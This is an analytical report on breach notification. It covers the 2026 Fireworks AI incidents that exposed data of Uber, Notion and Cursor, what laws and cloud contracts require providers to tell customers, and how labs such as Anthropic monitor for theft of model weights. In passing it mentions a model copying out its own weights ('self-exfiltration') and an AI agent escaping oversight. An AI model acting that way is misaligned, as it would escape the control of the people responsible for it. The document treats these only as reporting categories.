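Michael Toikach filed a proposed class action against Oracle in a federal court in Texas, alleging that Oracle had failed to notify affected people within the 60 days that state law allows, according to This Week Health's *Oracle Faces Class Action Over Alleged Data Breach Notification Failures*. The suit also covers a second breach, at Oracle Health, formerly Cerner. Computing's *Oracle grapples with dual data breaches* explains that intruders there reached patient data on an old server that Oracle had not yet moved to its cloud.

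Toikach's claim about the 60-day deadline may have been premature. Oracle Health said it learned of its breach on 20 February, and CybelAngel's source said Oracle first suspected the other breach in late February. Today's General Counsel's *Oracle Breach Fallout Piles Up, Class Action Filed* (2025) reported the suit on 16 April, but 60 days from 20 February ended on 21 April. Toikach would need an earlier starting date or would have to rely on a delay that continued after he sued.

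A larger set of lawsuits with a similar name concerns a different breach. In November 2025 Patricia Eagan sued Oracle over a data theft that July, according to Bloomberg Law's *Oracle's July Data Breach Exposed Customers' Data, Suit Says* (2025). The court lists her case as *In re Oracle Corporation Data Breach Litigation* (2025). In January 2026 a magistrate judge combined 34 related class actions under that case number for the stages before trial, according to Cohen & Malad's *Lynn Toops Named to Leadership in Oracle Data Breach Class Action*. A ruling on the July theft would not establish what the seller took from the login servers in early 2025, or whether Oracle was entitled to deny that its cloud had been breached.

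## The 2026 Fireworks AI breach through a rented cloud

Unlike Oracle's customers, some victims of the October 2026 Fireworks AI breach had no contract with the company whose servers the intruder had entered and were linked to it only through a chain of several contracts. Fireworks runs and trains open AI models for other companies and rents some of its machines from a cloud provider. Its customers include Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, the AI code editor Cursor, and the ride-hailing company Uber. Many of these companies' own users had probably never heard of Fireworks.

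Intruders got into Fireworks' systems twice in October 2026, as Greig reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). On 6 October, Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. On 23 October, an intruder attacked the outside cloud provider, and a day later used it to reach Fireworks' development machines. The intruders got in by different routes, though some press reports merge the two incidents.

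### The misuse of internal credentials

Fireworks published its first bulletin on 9 October. In it, the company said the intruder had read environment variables from evaluation jobs in a limited number of accounts, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). An evaluation job tests a model's answers, and environment variables are settings that a program receives when it starts. According to its documentation, Fireworks passes customers' stored secrets to these jobs as environment variables. The secrets can include keys to other companies' services, so an intruder who reads them may be able to enter systems that Fireworks doesn't run.

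The October bulletin reported no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, personal information or inference traffic (the requests users send to a running model and the answers they get). Fireworks revised this on 9 November, after finding that the breach affected account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" (update quoted in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*).

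Fireworks attributes this first breach to a criminal group that wanted to sell access to language models, a practice known as LLMjacking. The thief runs models with a stolen key, or sells the key, and the key's owner gets the bill. The security company Wiz traced two keys stolen through one of the platforms attacked that autumn. Someone tested each key within 30 minutes of the theft. Heavy use began on the fourth day in one case and after seven days in the other, and the total cost for both keys was more than $100,000 at list prices. A customer that hears of a theft after a week may already have a large bill.

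### The attack through the cloud provider

In the second incident, the intruder used the cloud provider to reach Fireworks' development machines and ran an unauthorised program there, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks detected this the same day. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, cites an unnamed source who said the breach included tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

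Fireworks could see what ran on its own machines, so the intruder's program may have made this breach easier to detect. The quick detection is therefore weak evidence that Fireworks would notice a less visible theft, such as someone copying the disks from the provider's side.

Neither Greig nor Bloomberg names the cloud provider, and no public account from the provider has emerged. Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for AI developers that reported incidents in October and early November, but it found no common flaw and too little evidence to blame one group for all of them. A matching date therefore would not show that one of these platforms was the provider. Without the provider's account, outsiders cannot tell how the intruder got into its systems, when the provider noticed, or whether it warned Fireworks before the intruder reached Fireworks.

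### Who learned what, and when

The table counts days from the date on which Fireworks detected each incident.

| Incident | Date in 2026 | Who | What happened or what they learned | Day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 October | Fireworks | Finds the misuse of its credentials | 0 |
| First | 7 October | Nobody yet | The intruder takes Uber's data | 1 |
| First | 7–9 October | Affected customers, including Uber on the 9th | Fireworks tells them of the breach | 1–3 |
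| First | 13 October | Uber | Establishes that the intruder reached drivers' data | 7 |
| First | 9 November | The public | Datasets and incomplete models were affected | 34 |
| First | 10 November | Uber's drivers | Date of Uber's notice in California | 35 |
| Second | 23 October | Cloud provider | An intruder attacks it; the date it noticed is not public | −1 |
| Second | 24 October | Fireworks | Detects the intruder on its development machines | 0 |
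| Second | 2 November | Notion | Intruders accessed a small dataset, apparently test data | 9 |
| Second | 6 November | Notion | The intruders may have accessed real customer data | 13 |
| Second | 8 November | Notion | Fireworks confirms which data was affected | 15 |
| Second | 9 November | Notion's affected customers; the public | Notion contacts its customers; Fireworks updates its bulletin | 16 |
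| Not stated | 30 October | Cursor's users | Cursor distributed a malicious extension | – |
| Not stated | 13 November | Cursor's users | The attack began with a key that Cursor had given Fireworks | – |

Judging from the dates, Notion's data appears to have leaked in the second incident, which would mean Fireworks took nine days to tell Notion. If the data leaked in the first incident, Fireworks took 27 days.

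There were three steps between Fireworks' detection and the users' notice, and the longest delay came at a different step for Uber than for Notion.

| Step | Uber | Notion |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks detects the incident and tells its customer | 3 days | 9 days |
| The customer learns which data was affected | 4 days | 6 days |
| The customer notifies its own users | 28 days | 1 day |
| Total | 35 days | 16 days |

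Fireworks caused most of Notion's delay, because Notion could not start looking until Fireworks called and then needed Fireworks to identify the files. Uber caused most of its drivers' wait, since it had known since 13 October that the intruder had reached personal data. Having to find names and addresses for many people and file notices in several states explains some of the 28 days. Whittaker writes in *Uber confirms hackers stole thousands of drivers’ license information in data breach* that Uber began notifying drivers after it heard from Fireworks, so some may have received a notice before 10 November.

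### Why Notion first heard "test data"

Infobae's *Notion confirmó que conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas* (2026) gives the fullest timeline. On 2 November, Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small set of data. The initial analysis found synthetic (invented) test data and no customer information. It isn't clear whether Fireworks or Notion did this analysis.

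The data turned out to include transcripts of real conversations with Notion's AI assistant. Notion had sent them to Fireworks to classify for Insights, a feature that shows administrators how their staff use the assistant. Most transcripts did not identify the author or the workspace, the area in Notion that a company or team shares.

Notion's timeline doesn't explain the mistake, but the circumstances suggest a reason. Notion says Fireworks had promised by contract not to retain its data, so neither company would have expected real conversations in storage. The second intruder had also entered development machines, where programmers commonly use invented data. A transcript without a name or a workspace number would look much like an invented one to anyone who checked only a few files. To recognise the conversations as real, someone probably had to compare them with Notion's records, which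 Fireworks didn't have.

On 3 November, Notion disconnected from Fireworks and deleted everything it had stored there. This protected the remaining data from further theft, but it may also have removed the files Notion could most easily have used to check the first assessment. Three days later, Notion learned that the assessment might be wrong. Fireworks evidently had other records, because it could still identify the affected dataset on 8 November.

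Notion's users lost at least four days because of the mistake, the time between the first call and the warning about real data. Notion advises anyone who typed a password or key into the assistant during the incident to replace it. On 11 November, it revoked keys to its own service that it had found in affected users' messages. If the intruder copied those keys on 24 October, they had been exposed for 18 days.

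Notion said that under 1 per cent of workspaces were affected. It gave the owners of those workspaces a page for reviewing the stolen data and a link to pass on to members, who could use it to download their own transcripts. An employee who had pasted a password into a conversation could therefore be fifth in the chain, after the cloud provider, Fireworks, Notion and the employer.

### Uber's alerts and Fireworks' credentials

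Uber had switched on alerts for the storage that held its stolen data, but they did not go off, according to ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach*, which quotes Uber's filing in Iowa. Uber had set up this storage for Fireworks' work, and the intruder used Fireworks' valid credentials and the usual routes for moving data. The reads therefore looked authorised, as in the earlier example of a researcher's stolen credentials.

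Uber dates the theft to 7 October, a day after Fireworks found the intruder and two days before Fireworks told Uber. The intruder could therefore still get into Uber's storage after Fireworks had begun to respond. Fireworks could revoke credentials on its own platform, but probably only Uber could cancel a key to Uber's storage. If Fireworks had called on the evening of 6 October just to warn that keys might have leaked, Uber could have had time to cancel them. Fireworks told Uber within three days, which is faster than in most of the cases from 2022 to 2025 but too late to prevent this theft.

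According to the Iowa filing, Uber's own cloud security team supervised the storage, which probably explains why Uber needed only four days to establish that the intruder had reached drivers' data. Uber could start from its own records, while only Fireworks and its provider could examine the machines that held Notion's transcripts. Gil's *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers’ Data Through an AI Startup* instead describes the storage as Uber's account with Fireworks, so the boundary between the two companies' systems may have been less clear than the filing suggests.

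The stolen data included images of driving licences and the text extracted from them. Early notices from three US states listed 7,870 drivers. Uber later told Oregon that it had notified 149,346 people in total, according to UA.News' *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers*.

### From Cursor's key to its users

Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage bucket that the two companies used to share data. The key allowed only reading, but this was enough to start a much larger breach. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* summarises Cursor's report of 13 November:

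1. The intruder copied records of users' sessions with Cursor's coding agent, most of them from 2025. The records came from users who had not switched on Cursor's privacy mode.
2. Some records contained passwords or keys in readable form. The intruder used them to enter online services that Cursor rents from other companies, and copied support data, archived source code and further credentials.
3. On 29 October, the intruder used a stolen internal credential to put a malicious copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, into Cursor's extension marketplace.

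The copy tried to install a backdoor that would let the intruder log in to a programmer's computer. It was available for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users received it. The backdoor would have failed on many Windows and Mac computers because the remote login service it needed was switched off.

Cursor's monitoring had detected the intruder before this. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* reports that Cursor revoked the Fireworks key and replaced the exposed credentials, but the intruder already had a credential that could publish extensions. Cloudflare made a similar mistake after the Okta breach, when it failed to replace four credentials.

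Cursor told users about the extension on 30 October, the day after it appeared. Its notice, relayed in CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*, gave the times to the minute and described what the extension tried to do, which was enough for a programmer to check a computer. The explanation that the attack began with a key held by Fireworks came 14 days later.

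Neither summary of Cursor's report dates the theft of the key or links it to either Fireworks incident. If the intruder found the key on the development machines on 24 October, the intruder reached Cursor's marketplace within five days, and the malicious extension appeared four days before Fireworks first warned Notion. If the intruder took the key in the first incident, the key may have stayed valid after Fireworks warned affected customers. Whether Fireworks had warned Cursor by then is not public.

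Outside researchers also found the extension. In Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), the Mac security company Phorion says it was on Open VSX, a public marketplace that supplies extensions to Cursor and other editors. Cursor later said that Open VSX was unaffected and that the intruder had altered Cursor's own stored copies. Phorion could analyze the malicious program, but Cursor was better able to determine where it had entered the supply chain.

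### What each company could investigate

Each company had records that the others needed. The table is reconstructed from the companies' accounts and from how evidence is usually divided in a rented cloud.

| Company | What it could examine | What it needed from another company |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Its own hosts and control plane | What Fireworks kept on the machines |
| Fireworks | Its development machines and the use of its credentials | How the intruder got through the provider; whose conversations the files contained |
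| Notion | Its own conversations and workspaces | Which files the intruder had accessed |
| Cursor | Its bucket, internal services and marketplace | How the key leaked from Fireworks |
| Uber | The storage it had set up for Fireworks | A warning that Fireworks' credentials were in the wrong hands |

Contracts kept these records apart as much as technology did. Notion had no agreement with the cloud provider and no evident right to question it. Fireworks could question the provider but would have to rely on its answers, just as Notion relied on Fireworks. Journalists met the same obstacle when Uber referred Whittaker's questions to Fireworks, whose spokesperson confirmed the breach but did not address the questions.

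Notion told customers who had not received a notice that they did not need to act for now, and promised to write to any affected customers it identified later. This assurance depends on Fireworks' list of affected files, which may depend on what the cloud provider's logs contain. A gap at any of these levels could cause Notion to miss an affected customer without noticing.

### What Fireworks disclosed promptly

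Fireworks made its first disclosure faster than Okta or Oracle had. It began telling affected customers the day after it detected the misuse and finished within three days. It published a bulletin on the third day, before the press had exposed the breach, and named the kind of data it knew the intruder had read. Customers who had stored secrets for evaluation jobs could replace them at once.

Fireworks also corrected itself openly. In its November update, Fireworks explained what it had known when it published the first bulletin and what it had found since. Microsoft, by contrast, left its mistaken account of the stolen signing key uncorrected for months. Fireworks hired Unit 42, the investigation team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and notified law enforcement.

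Fireworks's record on the second incident is worse. It knew of the intrusion on 24 October, but Notion did not hear about it until nine days later, and the public until 16 days later. Fireworks may have spent that time working out whose data was on the machines, but it could have told every customer on the first day that an intruder had reached its development systems and that it did not yet know whose data was there. Notion cut its connection the morning after it heard, so it would probably have done so more than a week earlier if Fireworks had warned it on 24 October.

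### Whether the intruders took complete weights

Fireworks has acknowledged that the first incident affected model weights, but has not said that any were complete. ITPro quotes the bulletin as listing "incomplete model weights and datasets". TechRadar quotes a reference to "impact" on "incomplete models", which leaves open whether the intruder copied the files or only had access to them.

Two other reports omit the word "incomplete". The Russian business site Инк, whose account covers only the second incident, lists model weights among the compromised data. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* says the breach compromised "model weights and datasets for certain customers". Both cite Fireworks, so they are probably loose summaries of the same bulletin. A theft of complete weights remains unconfirmed.

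The owners of the models are not publicly known either. Notion, Cursor and Uber have described stolen conversations, session records and driving licences, but none has reported losing model weights. An owner who relied on the October bulletin would have believed for 31 days that there was no evidence of access to its models, unless Fireworks privately told it otherwise before updating the bulletin.

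"Incomplete" could mean several things, some much worse for the owner than others. If the intruder got half the files of a large model, the model would probably not run. A checkpoint saved halfway through training does run, and may be nearly as good as the final version. Companies also often adapt an open model by training a small set of additional weights. These are useless alone, but a thief can download the open model for free and combine the two. An affected owner could tell which case applies by asking Fireworks for the names, sizes and hashes of the files and comparing them with its own copies.

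## What the law obliges a provider to tell its customers

The owner of a model on Fireworks' machines depended on Fireworks to report a theft, and Fireworks may have depended on its own cloud provider. Law and contract determine whether such companies must tell their customers. Most breach laws require a company to tell a regulator or its investors, who need not inform the customer whose data the thief took. A provider can therefore meet every legal deadline without a lab learning that its model was stolen.

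### The rules in force

The table covers six sets of rules. GDPR is the EU's data protection law, and NIS2 is its cybersecurity directive for important industries, including cloud computing. DORA covers the digital security of banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU. In the United States, banking regulators have a rule for banks and their service providers, and Item 1.05 of the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Form 8-K applies to listed companies. FedRAMP is the programme that approves cloud services for US federal agencies.

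| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Required content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33(1) | Breach of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Data protection authority | Without undue delay; where feasible, within 72 hours of awareness | Nature and scale of the breach, a contact, likely consequences, countermeasures |
| GDPR, Article 33(2) | Breach of personal data at a company that handles it for another | The company it works for | Without undue delay after awareness | No list |
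| NIS2, duty to authorities | Significant incident | National authority or response team | Warning within 24 hours, report within 72 hours, final report a month later | At first, whether the cause seems malicious; later, severity, impact and cause |
| NIS2, duty to customers | Significant incident likely to harm the service | Customers, "where appropriate" | Without undue delay | No list |
| DORA | Major incident at a financial firm | Supervisor; also clients whose financial interests suffer | Supervisor: 4 hours after the firm classes the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after awareness. Clients: without undue delay | For clients, the incident and the firm's countermeasures |
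| US bank service-provider rule | Incident likely to materially disrupt or degrade a bank's service for four hours or more | The bank | As soon as possible | No list |
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Incident that the company judges material | Investors | Four business days after that judgement | Nature, scope, timing and material impact |
| FedRAMP | Confirmed or suspected incident | Agency customers, FedRAMP and, for suspected attacks, CISA | One hour after the provider identifies it | What the provider knows, with regular updates |

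Under GDPR, a lab is normally the controller of the personal data it keeps in a cloud, meaning that it decides why and how to use the data. The provider is the processor, which handles the data on the lab's behalf. Under Article 33, *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, the processor must tell the controller about any breach of personal data, even one it thinks harmless. The exception for low risks applies only to the controller's duty to notify the regulator. The list of what a report must contain, reproduced in Fieldfisher's *Article 33*, also applies only to the controller's report, although a separate article requires the processor to help the controller comply.

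When a financial firm rents a service for a critical function, DORA requires the contract to include the provider's reporting duties and the firm's right to inspect and audit the provider. These terms cover much of what a lab would want from its provider, but customers outside DORA have to bargain for them.

The US bank rule requires a service provider to warn its customers directly, but only about disruption. An intruder who copies a bank's files without slowing anything down does not trigger it.

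Listed companies must still make their SEC filings alongside any reports that newer rules require, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*. But a company has to file only if the incident is material to the company itself. The theft of one tenant's files could be disastrous for the tenant without affecting a large provider's share price.

### A theft from one customer under NIS2

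NIS2 comes closest to covering stolen weights, because it is not limited to personal data. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) defines which incidents at a cloud provider are significant. Under one criterion, an incident is significant if a suspected malicious act has compromised the confidentiality of stored data "related to the provision of a cloud computing service", however few users are affected. If nobody suspects malice, as with a configuration mistake, a loss of confidentiality normally counts only if it affects more than 5 per cent of the service's EU users or more than a million of them, whichever is fewer.

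The files that customers keep in a provider's storage probably count as such data. If so, maliciously copying a single lab's checkpoints would be a significant incident. The criterion for stolen trade secrets covers only the provider's own secrets, so the theft of a customer's model weights would not meet it. The theft might also qualify because of its cost. An incident is significant if it could cost the provider more than €500,000 or 5 per cent of its annual turnover, whichever is lower, and the Commission counts compensation paid to customers.

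The provider would therefore have to report the theft to an authority, but its duty to tell the lab is less certain. Article 23 of the European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022), reproduced in Advisera's *NIS 2 Chapter 4 Article 23*, requires companies to notify customers "where appropriate" of significant incidents that are "likely to adversely affect the provision of those services". The storage service keeps running as usual when a thief copies a checkpoint, so the provider could argue that the theft did not affect the service. The lab could reply that keeping its files confidential is part of the service.

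Each member state puts the directive into its own law, and national authorities may interpret it differently. In its summary, *NIS 2 Incident Notification*, Ireland's cybersecurity agency (NCSC) leaves out the condition about harm to the service. The agency adds that an authority may inform the public, or require the company to do so, when this is in the public interest. That power could help a lab, but an authority seems unlikely to use it for a theft from one customer.

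### Two laws not yet in force

The US Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but the reporting duties begin only after CISA issues a final rule. CISA sent that rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still pending on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

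A proposed rule would require companies in 16 sectors, including information technology, to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that they had occurred. These reports would not go to customers, but a lab might benefit indirectly because CISA says it uses such reports to warn potential targets. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that the rule would also make companies keep records related to a reported incident for two years. Many of the logs in the Microsoft and Okta cases expired within months. If a lab learned of a theft after 18 months, the provider might still have the relevant records, but the lab would need the provider's consent or a court order to see them.

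Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would create a duty to notify customers directly. The UK government's *Incident reporting* (2025) says current cybersecurity rules do not require any regulated company to tell customers that an incident has probably affected them. Today the regulator can inform the public or order the provider to do so, according to Bird & Bird's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*.

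The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), as introduced, sets out this sequence for a cloud provider:

1. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, the provider sends the Information Commission, the regulator, a brief notice.
2. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it sends a full report.
3. After the full report, it takes reasonable steps to work out which UK customers the incident is likely to harm.
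4. It then notifies those customers, describing the nature of the incident and explaining why it thinks the incident is likely to harm them.

The provider must complete the last two steps "as soon as reasonably practicable". When it decides whom to notify, it must consider whether the incident has probably compromised the confidentiality of a customer's data. A theft of weights would therefore count even if the service never stopped.

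The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November 2026, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' response on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The article reports that providers would also have to keep customers informed as an incident develops, which the clause on cloud providers did not require in 2025. The reporting duties will need further regulations after the bill becomes law, and the government plans to consult on what counts as "significant" before the duties take effect.

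The Lords also added a clause about AI agents. Miller explains in *Cyber security* that it lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. The clause would not apply to a human intruder who copied a lab's weights.

### When the clock starts

Many of these deadlines start when a company becomes "aware" of an incident. Suppose a provider's monitoring flags unusual reads on day −6, the lab reports a suspicious login on day −4, and the provider establishes on day 0 that an intruder copied the lab's weights.

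The European Commission says a company becomes aware of an incident under NIS2 when it has made an initial assessment and has "a reasonable degree of certainty that a significant incident has occurred". Neither the alert nor the lab's call is enough, although the provider must assess both "in a timely manner". The 24 hours to report start on day 0, or earlier if the provider was already reasonably certain. A provider that receives warnings from customers, as Okta did weeks before it announced its breach, must therefore investigate but does not yet have to report.

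GDPR works similarly. According to Thomas Helbing's *Notification to the Supervisory Authority (Article 33 GDPR)*, a company becomes aware of a breach when it is sufficiently certain that the breach affects personal data, and it must report before the 72 hours are up if it can. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, considers a controller aware once its processor has told it about the breach. A slow provider therefore delays the lab's report to the regulator as well.

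Other rules use other starting points:

- FedRAMP includes suspected incidents, so a provider with federal customers might have to report on day −6 or day −4.
- CIRCIA requires a reasonable belief, which could come shortly before day 0.
- The SEC's four days start only when the company decides that the incident is material. It must decide without unreasonable delay, but it may conclude that the incident is not material and never file.

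The UK bill does not define awareness. In evidence to Parliament, Microsoft (2026) asked for clarification that a company is aware only after it has assessed the facts and concluded that the incident meets the legal thresholds. Microsoft said the investigation should be prompt but proposed no time limit, noting that the time needed would vary. Without a limit, a provider that investigated slowly would gain more time to report.

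### The stolen weights on day 0

In this example of how the rules apply to that theft, the provider is listed in the United States and has customers there, in Britain and in the EU. The lab rents directly from the provider and is neither a financial firm nor a government agency. On day 0, the provider finds that an intruder copied the lab's weights but no personal data.

| Rule | Must the provider tell the lab? | By when | Reason |
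|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | No | – | The thief took no personal data |
| NIS2 | Perhaps | Without undue delay; no fixed day | Only "where appropriate", and only if the theft is likely to harm the service. The authority hears by day 1 and again by day 3 |
| DORA | No | – | The lab is not a financial firm |
| US bank rule | No | – | The lab is not a bank, and the service kept running |
| SEC Form 8-K | No | – | Investors hear of it, and only if it is material to the provider |
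| FedRAMP | No | – | The lab is not a federal agency |
| CIRCIA | No; not in force | – | CISA would hear by day 3 |
| UK bill | Not yet; yes once in force, if the lab is a UK customer and the incident is significant | As soon as reasonably practicable after the full report, which is due by day 3 | The theft compromised the confidentiality of the lab's data |

None of these rules sets a fixed deadline for telling the lab about the theft. An EU authority could have received two reports by day 3 while the lab had still not been told.

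If the thief had also copied a spreadsheet with the names of the lab's users, GDPR would oblige the provider to tell the lab about the breach of that spreadsheet. US state breach laws have a similar gap. California's, for example, requires a company that stores someone else's data to notify the owner immediately of a breach, but only a breach of personal information.

The lab might argue that the weights themselves contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board said in 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, because someone may be able to extract information about people from it. If a regulator accepted the argument for this model, the provider's GDPR duty would apply. The argument would probably come too late, because the lab can make it only after learning of the theft.

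The provider also owes these duties only to its direct customers. A lab that rented the machines through another company would depend on that company's legal duties and contract.

### What cloud contracts promise

A contract can fill the gap these laws leave, depending on how it defines an incident. The large providers publish standard data protection terms, which differ on whether they cover a customer's non-personal files. The table compares four sets of these terms. Providers revise them, and large customers can negotiate their own.

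| Provider | Data the notice duty covers | Would it cover the weights? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | "Customer data", which its data processing addendum defines as personal data | No | Without undue delay after awareness |
| Google Cloud | Customer data of any kind on systems that Google controls | Yes | Promptly and without undue delay after awareness |
| Microsoft | Customer data of any kind, including software | Yes | Promptly and without undue delay after awareness |
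| Oracle | Personal information | No | At most 24 hours after Oracle confirms the breach |

A lab could easily misread the AWS wording, because most people would take "customer data" to include everything a customer stores. Oracle's deadline is the firmest of the four, but it starts only once a breach is confirmed and would not apply to the lab's weights.

These terms cover breaches of the provider's security. If a thief uses credentials stolen from a researcher's laptop, the provider can reasonably say that its own security was not breached and that it owes no notice. If a thief forges a token with the provider's signing key, the provider's security has been breached. The lab may be unable to tell these two thefts apart, so whether it is owed notice depends on what the provider finds to be the cause.

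Cloud providers' standard terms give customers little access to evidence. Google promises to describe the incident, the affected resources and its countermeasures, and Microsoft promises "detailed information". Neither commits to giving customers the internal logs that support its description of the incident. For checks on their security, the providers mainly refer customers to reports by outside auditors.

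A lab with enough bargaining power could ask for a clause with these features:

- It names model weights, checkpoints and credentials as protected data.
- The provider must send a first warning within 24 hours of reasonably suspecting access, and details later.
- The provider must immediately preserve all logs of access to the lab's data, including access by its own staff and systems, and give the lab the relevant entries.
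- The provider must obtain the same promises from any company whose machines it rents.

The EU already requires several of these terms in contracts for banks' critical services, so large providers that serve banks have experience with them. A smaller lab may have to accept standard terms and choose its provider based on them.

### When the lab itself must report a theft

Some AI laws require a model's developer to report the theft of its weights. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate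 authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition includes "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury". Exfiltration means copying data out. A lab that discovered a silent theft on day 0 would not have to report it under this part of the definition unless somebody was hurt. The definition also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, but only once that harm has happened. California would therefore normally hear about a theft only after the stolen model had injured someone.

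New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 covered the "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape of the model weights" if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, so it could have covered a theft before anyone was hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the act on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. The amended act follows California's definition of a critical safety incident, including the condition about death or injury, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred.

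Developers of the most capable AI models can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires them to report serious incidents. Signatories promise to report a "serious cybersecurity breach", including "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", to the European Commission's AI Office within five days of becoming aware that their model was involved. "Self-exfiltration" means that a model copies its own weights out. The commitment applies even if nobody is injured. Of the three rules, this is the only one that would clearly make the lab report the day-0 theft.

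All these deadlines depend on what the lab knows. If the provider tells a signatory on day 30, the signatory has until day 35 to report to the AI Office. A lab that never hears from its provider and discovers nothing itself breaks no rule by not reporting. None of the three rules requires the cloud provider to warn the lab, so regulators who want to know about stolen models rely on a notice that no law clearly requires on the day-0 facts.

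### The case for faster notice

The UK government justifies its bill by arguing that customers cannot limit the damage from a breach they don't know about. This applies to stolen model weights too, even though nobody can undo the copying. A lab that learns of the breach quickly can replace credentials, move its next model elsewhere and save logs before they expire. If the lab saves a checkpoint every four hours and the intruder still has access, a three-day delay in notification exposes another 18 checkpoints, each probably better than the last.

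A deadline would also reduce the provider's conflict of interest. The provider decides whether to make an announcement that may drive customers away, and without a fixed date it can keep postponing that announcement by extending its investigation.

The main objection to early reporting is that it can produce many useless reports. The UK bill would widen the definition of an incident to include events merely capable of causing harm. Microsoft says a cloud provider that blocks millions of automated login attempts a day might have to report each one, and that these reports would hide serious incidents. It also wants an incident's significance to be judged without counting data that is only "likely" to be compromised.

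This objection is strong against sending every near miss to a regulator, but weaker against warning a particular customer. The bill requires notices only to customers whom an incident is likely to harm, and a blocked login harms nobody. Microsoft's proposal on likely compromises would also exclude some cases in which a warning is most useful, because a provider with incomplete logs may never be certain that an intruder copied a file.

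Early information may also be wrong, as British investigators found in 2023 and Notion found in 2026. A short deadline makes such mistakes more likely if the notice must explain the breach, but much less so if it only has to say that someone may have accessed the customer's files and that the cause is unknown.

Customers may ignore genuine notices, as some Microsoft customers did in 2023. In a survey for Exclaimer, which sells products for business email, 46 per cent of 1,000 UK adults had questioned whether a message they received was genuine, Business Quarter reports. Exclaimer advises companies to set up trusted channels before an incident and give customers an independent way to check a warning. A lab and its provider can do this more easily than a company with millions of users, for instance by exchanging their security teams' phone numbers.

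Secrecy can also be useful while the intruder still has access, because a public announcement might prompt them to erase evidence or copy more data. A private call to the affected lab carries less risk, and a law could allow a short delay in notification when the police ask for one.

The objections mostly concern what a notice must contain and how many people receive it, so they do not rule out a narrow duty with a short deadline. The UK bill already allows a brief first notice, but only to the regulator. Customers have to wait until the provider has sent the full report. Parliament could require providers to send the same brief notice, also within 24 hours, to any customer whose data an intruder has probably accessed.

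A provider's duty to tell customers about a breach should not depend on the provider's estimate of the harm. Microsoft told Parliament that data centre operators usually cannot see how their customers' systems are built. A storage provider may likewise know that someone read 2,000 files from a bucket but not that the files together make up a model. The lab that stored them would recognise them immediately from their names.

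## Whether a lab's own monitoring would catch a theft of weights

A lab that can't count on its provider to notify it of a breach can still monitor its own weights. It can record who requests them, look for unfamiliar programs on the machines that hold them, and measure how much data leaves its network. These checks work best against a thief who comes in through the lab's own accounts or servers, and nearly all of them will fail to detect one who copies the files from the provider's side.

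### What Anthropic monitors

The research institute RAND proposed a scale for such defences in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, summarise its five levels by the attackers that each would probably stop:

| Level | Attackers the defences would probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
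| 2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in most of their standard operations |
| 5 | The top such institutions, in most of their top-priority operations |

In May 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released a model under a stricter internal standard called ASL-3 and reported that it had added more than 100 security controls. The table lists the measures in its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that seem most likely to reveal a theft.

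| Measure | How it works | What could raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Two-party control | An employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical key, gives a reason and waits for a second person's approval, which soon expires | A request that nobody expected |
| Software control | Company devices block programs that are not on an approved list | Malware trying to start |
| Central logging | Automated tools analyse security events from many systems | Unusual activity |
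| Egress limits | Data can leave the systems that hold weights only at a limited rate | An unusual volume of outgoing data |
| Honeypots | Decoy systems that nobody has a reason to use | Any use at all |

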